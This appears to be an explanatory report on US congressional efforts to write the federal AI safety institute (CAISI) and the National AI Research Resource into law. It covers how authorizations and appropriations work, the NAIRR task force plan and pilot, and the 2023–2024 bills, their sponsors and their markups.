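# US bills to make the federal AI safety institute and public AI computing permanent

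## How Congress sets up and pays for a research body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) are small parts of the US federal government that work on artificial intelligence. CAISI tests advanced AI models and writes voluntary guidance on them. NAIRR gives researchers and students computing power, data, models and training. The executive branch created both, and neither has a law of its own. Since 2023, members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills to write one or the other into law. As of December 6, 2026, none of those bills had passed into law.

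### The two bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence." *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported on NASA's rush to obey the same order. This report uses CAISI because Congress has mostly debated the center under that name and it causes less confusion. The center's duties include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, leading unclassified tests of whether models pose risks in areas such as cyberattacks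 or biological and chemical weapons, and examining foreign models for problems such as hidden backdoors (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). It runs on $10 million a year and, as of November, had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at US universities, runs NAIRR. Companies and federal agencies contribute computing time, data and models, and NSF connects researchers with them. The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 and has since involved more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners, by NSF's count. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that the pilot was due to end in January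 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. That arrangement may not last, because the new operations center behind the change runs on a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026), and no law obliges NSF to make another.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has worked on bills for both bodies, told a House hearing in early 2026 that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Whether a statute would solve that problem depends on what a federal body's existence can be based on.

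### Who can create a body, and who can end it

The fastest way to create a federal body is for the president to sign an executive order or for a cabinet secretary to reorganize a department, neither of which requires a vote in Congress. But the president, the secretary or their successors can close, rename or redirect the body just as quickly. In October 2026, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information that was relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration did not seek a vote in Congress on the plan.

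An agency may perform only those functions that a statute gives it in some form. Saturno (2023), of the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains this rule in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. CAISI and NAIRR rely on the broader statutes of NIST and NSF. Those statutes allow the two programs but do not require them, so NIST could drop CAISI at any time.

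Congress can also create a body just by funding it. An appropriation is a law, normally annual, that lets an agency spend money from the Treasury. If it includes money for an institute that no other law mentions, the agency may set up and run the institute. Saturno quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as saying that such an appropriation "carries its own authorization". But that permission lasts only as long as the money, and Congress can end the body by leaving the funding out of the next act. A president cannot strike the funding once it is law. To cancel it, a president has to ask Congress under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, though presidents have tested how far that act binds them.

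A research body is more secure if Congress creates it through an authorization, a law that sets up a body or program and defines its duties. The law often names a sum that Congress may later provide, but does not provide the money itself. An authorization may be permanent or have an expiry date. While it is in force, only Congress can end the body, by passing a second law with either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A president can request no money for the body or leave its top job empty, but cannot abolish it by order.

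Congress is supposed to authorize an activity before funding it. The House has had a formal rule requiring this since 1837, and the Senate since 1850. Under the House rule, any member may raise a point of order, a formal objection, against money for a purpose that no law has authorized. An executive order does not count as authorization unless it derives from a statute. The rule exempts public works already in progress, but the House has read that exception narrowly, and Saturno lists scientific investigations among the examples that have not qualified.

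The rule against unauthorized appropriations is in practice a weak threat to a research body without a statute. The House can accept an agency's general statute as sufficient authorization, and it can waive the rule. The Senate applies its own version mainly to amendments that individual senators offer on the floor. Some Treasury Department programs have never had an explicit authorization and receive appropriations anyway, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. The lack of a statute does not by itself stop Congress from paying for CAISI or NAIRR, but it does mean that nothing obliges the executive branch to keep them.

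### The money, step by step

Suppose a new law creates a Federal Glass Institute and authorizes $20 million a year for it for five years. The institute now legally exists, has a list of duties and will soon have a director, but the authorization alone gives the director no money to spend. The $20 million is partly a recommendation and partly a ceiling, since under House rules anything above it would count as unauthorized. Saturno notes that even an authorization of "not less than" some amount leaves Congress free to provide less, or nothing.

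If the institute's duties would cost $20 million but the annual appropriations act provides $10 million for the fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30, the director can spend only $10 million. The duties in the authorizing law still apply, because a failure to provide enough money does not repeal them. The department generally cannot make up the difference with money that Congress provided for something else.

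The following year Congress misses the October 1 deadline and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's level. Funding is therefore based on last year's appropriation of $10 million, not the authorized $20 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025) explains that the White House budget office typically releases the money in proportion to time. A 73-day resolution, which covers a fifth of the year, therefore gives the director about $2 million. If Congress then extends the resolution to September 30, the year's total is again $10 million.

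| Stage | Authorized for the year | Basis for funding | What the director can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing law signed | $20 million | None yet | Nothing |
| First annual appropriation | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 73-day continuing resolution | $20 million | Last year's $10 million | About $2 million |
| Resolution extended to the full year | $20 million | Last year's $10 million | $10 million |

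Stopgap resolutions typically forbid agencies to spend the money on activities that had no funding the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025). If the stopgap had come straight after the authorizing law, before any regular appropriation, the institute would probably have received nothing. Congress can write in an exception, called an "anomaly", but someone has to request it. CAISI and NAIRR are better placed than a new institute because both already have money to carry forward. The restriction could still prevent them from spending money on a new program that a codifying law required them to start.

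Congress passed at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) found that these stopgaps covered at least some agencies for an average of 118 days a year between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 2025. Full-year resolutions are rarer, with four since 2000, but the latest, for fiscal 2025, covered all twelve regular appropriations bills. One of those, the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, funds both NIST and NSF. Most accounts in it stayed at their 2024 level, according to the CRS report *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025).

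Funding for a small body, such as the institute's $10 million, may not appear in the law at all. Appropriations acts often provide a lump sum for a large account, and the committee that wrote the bill explains in an accompanying statement how it wants the agency to divide the money. These instructions, called report language, do not bind an agency as a statute does (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). Congress still expects agencies to follow them, and agencies usually do, because the same committees will decide their budgets next year. Congress can also make the instructions binding by referring to them in the text of the act.

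A small body might care where Congress specifies its funding, because its share of a large account can be small. NIST's Scientific and Technical Research and Services account received about $1.25 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), so a $10 million item would be less than 1 percent of it. If the item appears only in report language, agency leaders could spend less on it without breaking the law. A full-year continuing resolution weakens such instructions further, because the recent ones had no committee reports of their own. Instructions from the year before may carry over, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how closely agencies followed them.

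### The route of a bill

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill to codify either body, it goes to the committee with jurisdiction over the subject. In the Senate that is normally the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Senate Commerce), and in the House the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (House Science). The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a markup, a meeting at which members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber, but most bills never get one.

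Senate Commerce and House Science write authorizations, but the House and Senate Appropriations Committees control the funding (Tollestrup and Saturno, 2014, *The Congressional Appropriations Process*). Each Appropriations Committee has a subcommittee that drafts the CJS bill. A sponsor who has persuaded House Science that CAISI deserves $20 million must therefore also persuade a different group of members, who have to fund NASA and the FBI from the same bill.

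After markup, a bill needs a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills get one. For bills with broad support, they use a faster procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments from the floor and requires a two-thirds majority. A more contested bill needs only a simple majority, but the House usually has to adopt a separate rule for debating it first, and leaders limit the floor time available for such bills.

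The Senate passes most minor legislation by unanimous consent. Party leaders circulate the bill to every senator's office, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. A single senator can stop this by placing a hold, which means telling the leadership that he or she will object. The senator may dislike the bill, or may want something unrelated from its sponsor or the administration. Even a bill with a large majority behind it has no quick way past a hold. The majority leader can get around one by filing for cloture, a motion to end debate that needs 60 of the 100 votes. This can take a week or more of Senate time, because there are required waiting periods and often two cloture votes, one to take up the bill and another to finish it. Leaders will spend that time on a tax bill but rarely on a center with a budget of $10 million, so a hold on a small bill is close to a veto.

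If both chambers pass the same text, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

Sponsors of small bills try to attach them to a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress expects to enact every year. The defense authorization act, for example, has passed annually for more than six decades. An attached measure no longer needs separate floor time or the consent of every senator. The 2020 statute that ordered the first plan for NAIRR became law as part of a defense authorization act. But many other members also try to attach their measures, and negotiators tend to leave out anything that the leaders of the responsible committee oppose. A hostile chair at Senate Commerce or House Science can therefore often block a measure here too.

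Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end expires, even if it cleared its committee without dissent or passed one chamber. Its sponsor must reintroduce it in the next Congress and start over, possibly with new committee chairs and a different majority. The last chance to pass a bill is the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the new Congress in January, when Congress often finishes its must-pass bills. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, so as of December 6, 2026, its unpassed bills had four weeks left.

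## The national AI research resource, from task force to first bill

Congress ordered a plan for the national AI research resource (NAIRR) three years before anyone could use the resource. It did so in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of the annual defense authorization act enacted on January 1, 2021, over a veto by President Trump that concerned other parts of the bill. Section 5106, now in the U.S. Code, required the director of NSF to work with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set up a task force, which would study whether the resource was feasible and advisable and propose a roadmap for building it. *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, a summary by the American Institute of Physics, describes a stand-alone bill with the same design.

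The statute required the plan to cover nine topics, including ownership, governance, security, civil liberties and long-term funding, but it did not create the resource or authorize money to build it. The task force had to disband 90 days after its final report, so its members would have no part in carrying out their recommendations.

### The shortage of computing

The most advanced AI research had come to need more computing than universities could afford. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final plan the statute called for, cites published estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters (the numerical values a model learns) cost about $50,000, and training one with 1.5 billion cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

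Federal supercomputers were an alternative, but they were already full. At the agency the task force used as a benchmark, researchers asked for more time than the machines could provide, and the task force put the oversubscription at about 125 percent. It argued that this gap drew talented people out of universities and into a few rich companies.

The task force also blamed unequal access for a lack of diversity among AI researchers, but its evidence for this was weaker. It cited an estimate that women earned about 20 percent of North American AI doctorates in 2020, which does not show that a shortage of computing was the cause.

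### What the task force proposed

The task force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. After 11 public meetings, they concluded that the country should build the resource, and they published their plan on January 24, 2023.

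The main users would be US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Small companies could also qualify if they had won certain federal research grants. Someone who wanted about $1,000 worth of computing for a class would fill in a simple form and get an answer within two weeks. Expert panels would review larger requests every quarter. Agencies could award computing time along with their research grants.

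In its first phase, the system would provide 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four graphics processors each. That would be enough to give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each, or to serve 25,000 people and also support up to 40 teams a year working on problems as large as training GPT-3. The task force wanted to triple this capacity near the end of the second year.

A majority of the task force chose NSF as the administrative home. An office there, with 8 to 10 federal employees, would hire and supervise an "operating entity", a nongovernmental organization that would run NAIRR day to day. This organization would build the website through which people applied for and used resources, but it would not own most of the computers. Universities, national laboratories and companies would compete to supply those. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the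 overall direction and help choose the suppliers. The task force considered leaving everything to one agency, which would have made responsibility clearer, but feared that NAIRR would then neglect researchers supported by other agencies.

This design made the funding more complicated. Congress would fund the operating entity through NSF, but would fund each participating agency separately for the computing and data it supplied. The CJS bill does not cover the Energy Department or the National Institutes of Health, so several appropriations subcommittees would have had to agree to fund parts of the same project.

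The computing would come from university and government machines, commercial cloud services and some experimental hardware. The task force eventually wanted at least 18 suppliers, and at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. The data would include open collections and restricted government records. Because training datasets can be too large to move quickly over the internet, the task force proposed storing many of them next to the computers that would process them.

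The task force's plan divided NAIRR into an open zone and a secure zone to protect sensitive data. Only approved people working on approved projects could use restricted data, and staff would check results before releasing them from the secure zone. All users would have to take annual training on privacy and civil rights. An ethics board would help write the rules for judging research proposals. The operating entity would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems and publish a register of projects with their methods, data and expected results.

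The reported cost of $2.6 billion over six years is correct, though rounded down. The yearly figures add up to $2.65 billion.

| Item | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
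| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The estimate is rougher than the table suggests. The task force looked at one agency's spending on advanced computing from fiscal 2016 to 2021 and calculated that properly serving every 1,000 users would have cost about $53 million over the period. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people for six years, but the plan described eventually serving 150,000. Both figures can be right only if computing becomes much cheaper or most new users need far less of it than earlier users did.

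The task force attached a draft bill that Congress could have introduced almost unchanged. The draft would have authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028.

### The CREATE AI Act, clause by clause

On July 27, 2023, four senators introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence). The bill follows the task force's draft closely, in many places word for word, but leaves out the funding.

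The NSF director would have to establish NAIRR within a year of enactment and open an office with at least three full-time employees to oversee it.

The director of OSTP would chair a steering subcommittee of officials from agencies with AI expertise or an interest in NAIRR. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, request the budget, help select the operating entity and measure NAIRR's performance every year. The bill allows member agencies to contribute computing or money but does not require it.

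NSF's office would choose the operating entity, a nongovernmental organization or a group of them, through open competition. The office would review the operator's work at least once a year and replace the operator if the work was unsatisfactory.

The bill's list of eligible users is nearly the same as the task force's, but the bill also bans anyone who works for or acts on behalf of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

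The operator could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier. Eligible users who needed more could buy extra computing at cost.

**Private contributions.** The office would set up a process for accepting donated resources from agencies "or other entities", which would include companies. The task force had suggested that donors might receive computing time or help with recruiting in return. The bill does not specify what donors could receive.

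**Priority for safety research.** The senators' bill would require a "significant percentage" of each year's computing to go to projects mainly about subjects such as the safety, security, privacy or trustworthiness of AI. These projects would also get priority if demand exceeded supply. The task force's draft bill had no such rule.

The bill does not specify how much funding NAIRR would get. It lists the computing, data, training and testing facilities that NAIRR must offer "subject to the availability of appropriations". If the bill had passed and Congress had then provided no money, NSF would still have had to set up an office and look for an operator, but NAIRR might have had no computers to offer.

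| Subject | Task force plan and draft bill | CREATE AI Act of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Home agency | NSF | NSF |
| Day-to-day operator | Nongovernmental organization | Nongovernmental organization |
| Federal office | 8 to 10 staff | At least 3 full-time employees |
| Chair of steering body | Director of the National AI Initiative Office, part of OSTP | Director of OSTP |
| Advisory boards | Four, including one on ethics | Number and subjects left open |
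| Large supercomputer | At least one | No requirement |
| Sales to people outside the eligible groups | Allowed | No provision |
| Reserved share for safety and related research | None | "Significant percentage" of computing |
| Authorized funding | $440 million a year for six years | No sum |

The senators also dropped the public register of projects and a section on the environmental effects of computing, and they softened the language on diversity. The draft bill listed greater diversity among AI researchers as one of NAIRR's four purposes, while the CREATE AI Act refers to better access for researchers and students, "including groups historically underrepresented in STEM". The senators added the testing and evaluation of AI systems as a purpose. They also required NAIRR to let researchers query AI models through software, which helps people who want to test a model but cannot afford to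 train one.

Leaving out the sum probably made the bill easier to support, since nobody had to vote for a $2.6 billion program. It would also have left the appropriations committees without a funding target from the authorizing committees.

### The sponsors and their reasons

The Senate sponsors were Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Cory Booker of New Jersey, and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the House version with Democrat Don Beyer of Virginia and Republicans Michael McCaul of Texas and Jay Obernolte.

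In the sponsors' joint announcement, published by Senator Cory Booker's office, the Democrats talked mostly about who gets to do AI research. Booker said the cost of data and infrastructure kept many capable people out. Eshoo pointed out that only a few large technology companies had the necessary tools, and she wanted universities, nonprofits and the government to have them too. Heinrich warned that irresponsible use of AI could threaten national security and civil rights, and said the bill would prepare workers for industries well beyond Silicon Valley.

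The Republican senators put more weight on national competition and on their own states. Young said the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development". Rounds expected universities in South Dakota, which were already doing AI research, to benefit. But Eshoo also mentioned national security, and Young also said that NAIRR would "democratize AI safety research".

NSF, Microsoft, Anthropic and two technology trade groups endorsed the bill. The House version eventually had 57 Democratic and 12 Republican sponsors, according to *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024.

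### The pilot

In October 2023, without waiting for Congress, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot version of NAIRR. NSF brought agencies, universities and companies together on November 7 to start designing the pilot, and opened it on January 24, 2024, exactly a year after the task force published its plan.

The task force had suggested a pilot using existing computers so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system. That pilot would have wound down once NAIRR was fully running in the second year. The actual pilot had no full system to replace it. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, calls it a proof of concept meant to "ignite the level of investment needed" for the rest of NAIRR.

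Ten other federal agencies joined NSF in the pilot, including the Energy and Defense Departments, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Twenty-five companies, nonprofits and philanthropies also joined, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Energy Department extended the life of Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, partly for the pilot. Other machines available at the start included Delta in Illinois, Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas, Neocortex in Pittsburgh and a collection of experimental AI hardware at Argonne National Laboratory (Taylor 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*).

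Among the other contributors, the chip company Cerebras gave time on its AI supercomputers and help from its engineers, and Databricks offered its data software. The Agriculture Department supplied the Census of Agriculture, its largest data collection. Datavant, a health data company, offered to help two medical research programs link patient records without exposing private information. NSF put no dollar value on any of this in its announcement, so it is hard to compare the pilot with the $450 million the task force wanted for the first year.

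NSF organized the work into four parts. NAIRR Open handled ordinary requests for computing and data, NAIRR Secure supported research that needed privacy protection, NAIRR Software worked on making systems compatible, and NAIRR Classroom supported teaching. The first projects were to focus on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Other early subjects were health care and environmental and infrastructure sustainability. NSF planned a broader call for proposals that spring.

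NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first, according to Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024). A project can involve many people, but this was still very small compared with the tens of thousands of researchers in the task force's first phase. The pilot grew from 10 partner agencies to 12, according to Bates' *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, an NSF article with a map of awards as of October 2024.

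### The case against a public resource

The most obvious objection is the cost. NSF received $700 million for AI research in fiscal 2023, according to a fact sheet on the bill from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. The task force's $440 million a year would equal 63 percent of that. Several agencies would have shared the cost, but unless Congress raised their budgets, the money could have come out of research grants.

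Supporters reply that a grant is of limited use to someone who cannot get time on a computer, and that sharing machines is cheaper than having every university buy its own. They also note that $440 million is little beside private investment in AI, which by the task force's figures reached about $93.5 billion in 2021, more than 200 times as much. But a program of this size could not let universities keep up with the largest companies, so the comparison is a better argument for giving many people moderate amounts of computing, which was most of what the task force proposed.

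AI hardware also goes out of date quickly, so the task force planned to spend $750 million on new resources every two years, replacing about a third of the system each time. But each purchase would stay in use for six years, so a third of the system would always be between four and six years old. The target for the supercomputer was not especially ambitious either. In 2023 the task force asked for a machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters, but Google had already built one with 1.6 trillion in 2021. Summit, the best-known computer in the pilot, had opened in 2018.

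Old machines are of little use for studying how the largest models behave during training, but they can be adequate for teaching, experiments on small models and many scientific uses of AI. Regular replacement keeps the system useful for that kind of work if the money arrives every two years. A single missed round would leave no equipment less than two years old. The CREATE AI Act directed the operator to keep modernizing NAIRR but set no replacement schedule.

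The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, was more concerned about administration. Its paper *CREATE AI Act of 2023* urges Congress to consider the overlapping responsibilities for funding and overseeing NAIRR, as well as possible diversity requirements. The task force had already removed the board of directors proposed in its interim plan, because the board and the steering committee might have given the operator conflicting orders. But under the bill, the operator would still answer to an office at NSF, while a separate group under OSTP would help choose the operator and direct how it allocated resources, so the office and the group could easily disagree.

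The objection about large cloud companies is harder to answer. NAIRR was supposed to reduce researchers' dependence on a few technology firms, but some of its money would go to those same firms for computing time. Researchers who learn to work on one company's cloud may also find it expensive to leave. In response, the task force wanted to spread the money across at least six awards in each round, none above $200 million, and to use a mix of public and commercial machines. Commercial clouds do have an advantage, since researchers can use new hardware there without waiting for the government to buy it.

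The CREATE AI Act kept the mix of public and commercial computing but dropped the supercomputer requirement. It did not set a minimum number of suppliers or limit award size. NSF could have added such rules itself, but a later director could have removed them. The pilot was even less secure, because companies chose what to donate and no law required them to continue.

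## The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 bills to write it into law

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), like the NAIRR pilot, began with the executive branch. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models but did not create a new body to do the work. Two days later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would set one up inside NIST.

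Raimondo did not need a new law to create the institute. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had added a section to NIST's founding statute directing the agency to work on AI standards, measurement and risk management, and the institute could operate under that section.

### The institute's first year

The Commerce Department set up the institute to develop voluntary safety standards and help educate businesses and the public about AI, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety that spring.

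Also in February, the institute opened a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to help develop tests and standards. In April it agreed to work with its British counterpart on testing models.

The institute published its first draft guidance in July 2024. The guidance was voluntary and covered how developers can keep people from misusing powerful models, for example to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The institute advised developers to estimate a model's dangers before building it, protect it from theft, and release it only once they had the risks under control.

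On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements, but it could not delay a release. Both companies signed voluntarily, and the government had no way to make their competitors do the same.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

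Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* on April 18, 2024, with Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who also sponsored the CREATE AI Act. The bill would have given the head of NIST a year to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". Because one already existed, the bill would in practice have prevented NIST from closing it.

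The April text gave the institute about 20 duties. The institute would research how to measure the safety, security and limitations of AI models. It would run regular tests, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It would also catalog the tests that companies and universities already used and check whether those tests worked.

The institute would also have written voluntary guidelines on subjects such as labeling AI-generated images, protecting privacy and tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. It would have extended NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, to cover generative AI.

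**Staff and hiring.** The institute would have had its own director, who could hire as many full-time employees as seemed appropriate, sign contracts, award grants and accept gifts, except from foreign governments. NIST can hire some technical experts outside the normal process and set their pay. The bill would have raised the limit on these experts from 15 to 30 and extended the power to the end of 2035. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, treats 30 as the limit on the AI safety institute's total staff, but it applies only to experts hired this way.

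**Standards.** The institute would have contributed to technical standards for testing AI models, the data used to train and evaluate them, and the computers they run on. The standards would have been "consensus-based", meaning that companies, researchers and others agree on them in standards organizations.

**Testbeds.** NIST would have had 180 days to start a testing program with the Energy Department and NSF, using the national laboratories' computers and staff. The program would have given priority to security risks, such as AI that can carry out cyberattacks by itself or help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and could have done some of the work in classified facilities. Companies could have volunteered their models for testing. The bill named the NAIRR pilot as one of the partners, so researchers might have used the pilot to help with the testing program's work,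 or the reverse. A separate testbed would have used AI to discover new materials.

**Prizes and data.** The White House science office (OSTP) would have drawn up a list of "grand challenges", which could include chip design, ship propulsion and detecting fentanyl at the border. Agencies would have had to announce at least three prize competitions or other research investments within a year of the list. OSTP would also have picked 20 government datasets to create or improve for training AI.

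**International cooperation.** The Commerce and State Departments and OSTP would have tried to form a coalition of like-minded governments to agree on AI standards and share information.

The bill did not authorize any particular sum for the institute or set an end date for it.

### What the institute could not do

The bill would not have given the institute power to compel anyone. The institute could have evaluated AI systems using public information or whatever companies chose to provide. A company could have refused to submit a model, kept its trade secrets and ignored every guideline. The bill stated that it gave NIST no new enforcement authority.

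If a developer volunteered a model for testing and the testers found that it could help someone make a dangerous virus, they could tell the developer, recommend changes and perhaps publish a report. The developer could still release the model the next day, and the government would have to rely on some other law to try to stop it.

The institute's lack of enforcement powers limited what it could achieve, because companies have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. But a body without such powers may get access more easily, since companies are more likely to show unreleased models to people who cannot fine them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements on those terms.

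### The sponsors and their reasons

The bill eventually had nine Senate sponsors, split evenly between the parties.

- **Democrats:** Cantwell, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York
- **Republicans:** Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota
- **Independent:** Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona

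Supporters of the bills most often cited competition with other countries as their reason. At the July markup, Cantwell told her committee that China and others were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that Britain, Japan, Canada and others had already created safety institutes, according to a transcript published by Forbes. She wanted the United States to lead in setting standards, which she said affect about 93 percent of world trade.

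In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Blackburn instead praised the bill for using laboratories like Oak Ridge in her state, helping with border security, and ordering Congress's auditor to report on federal rules that hold back AI. Young said he wanted AI to reflect democratic values, and that voluntary standards would allow innovation "while accounting for potential risks".

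More than 45 companies and other organizations signed a letter urging the committee to pass the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They argued that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, and that without the institute, other countries would write the definitions and tests. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill. Cantwell noted that Palantir, a defense software company, and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had both signed the letter.

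A common set of tests would save companies from having to satisfy each customer separately. Some companies may also have hoped that a voluntary institute would make binding rules less likely.

The senators said little about safety in their public case. In the April announcement, none of the four original sponsors used the word except in the institute's name. Hickenlooper came closest when he called for "responsible innovation". Zoe Lofgren of California, the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, later made the fullest argument based on safety. She said that AI was already creating hazards on the roads, that it posed longer-term risks to national security, and that scientists did not yet know how to measure those risks properly.

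### The Senate markup

The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to consider the bill in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). The day before the markup, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's top Republican, had since filed dozens of amendments to the AI bills, including one to replace this bill entirely.

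In his July 31 opening statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Sen. Cruz*, Cruz accused large AI companies of "regulatory capture", or shaping the government's rules for their own benefit. He said the companies exaggerated the dangers of AI, placed former employees in government to write policy, and then applauded a new bureaucracy that would protect them from competitors. He called the dangers theoretical and asked for narrow bills aimed at specific harms, such as his own bill on fake sexual images. The trade publication MeriTalk also quoted him calling the institute "radical" and saying that White House political officials and "members of big tech" ran it.

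Cruz had a point about the staff, given where Kelly and Christiano had worked, and about the companies' enthusiasm. But capture usually works through rules whose costs large firms can afford and small ones cannot, and this bill imposed no requirements on any company. He also argued that the bill would let the institute turn NIST's risk framework into the standard for regulating AI, but the version the committee approved does not mention the framework. Another agency could have based a rule on NIST's guidance with or without the bill.

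### How the bill changed

The approved version, which Cantwell and Young had rewritten, gives NIST 90 days to establish the institute, instead of the year allowed in the April text. It no longer gives the institute a named director or its own powers to hire staff, sign contracts and accept gifts. NIST could still have hired up to 30 technical experts through the special process.

The duties are also weaker. The institute could still assess AI systems, but it would "support" red-teaming, whereas the April text had it perform regular tests. The duties to help track harmful incidents and write privacy guidelines are gone. The word "safety" no longer appears in the institute's mission or list of duties, though it is in the institute's name.

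The new version does more to protect companies' secrets. Information a company marked as confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the AI Safety Institute could see it. The Future of Life Institute wanted an exception for national security. Without one, if confidential data showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, the AI Safety Institute apparently could not share those data with the Defense Department.

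The testbed program would now end after seven years. The Commerce Department would normally have to pay the national laboratories for their help, although the bill still authorized no money for testing. Prize competitions became optional, and the authority to hold them would expire after five years.

The rewritten bill would also create a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money to support NIST. NIST could transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation from money already authorized for the agency. The bill does not authorize any money for the institute itself.

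### The amendments on China and race

The committee accepted nine amendments to the rewritten bill as a package. Three came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican; three from Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat; two from Cruz; and one from Young.

One of Budd's amendments would have kept China out of the international coalitions on AI standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was meeting its World Trade Organization commitments. Even then, officials would have had to explain to Congress why cooperation was in the national interest. The Future of Life Institute objected that this could hinder technical cooperation on safety. But the ban applied only to coalitions formed under the bill, so US officials could still have talked to China directly and companies could still have taken part in international standards bodies. A separate provision would have barred organizations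 controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources.

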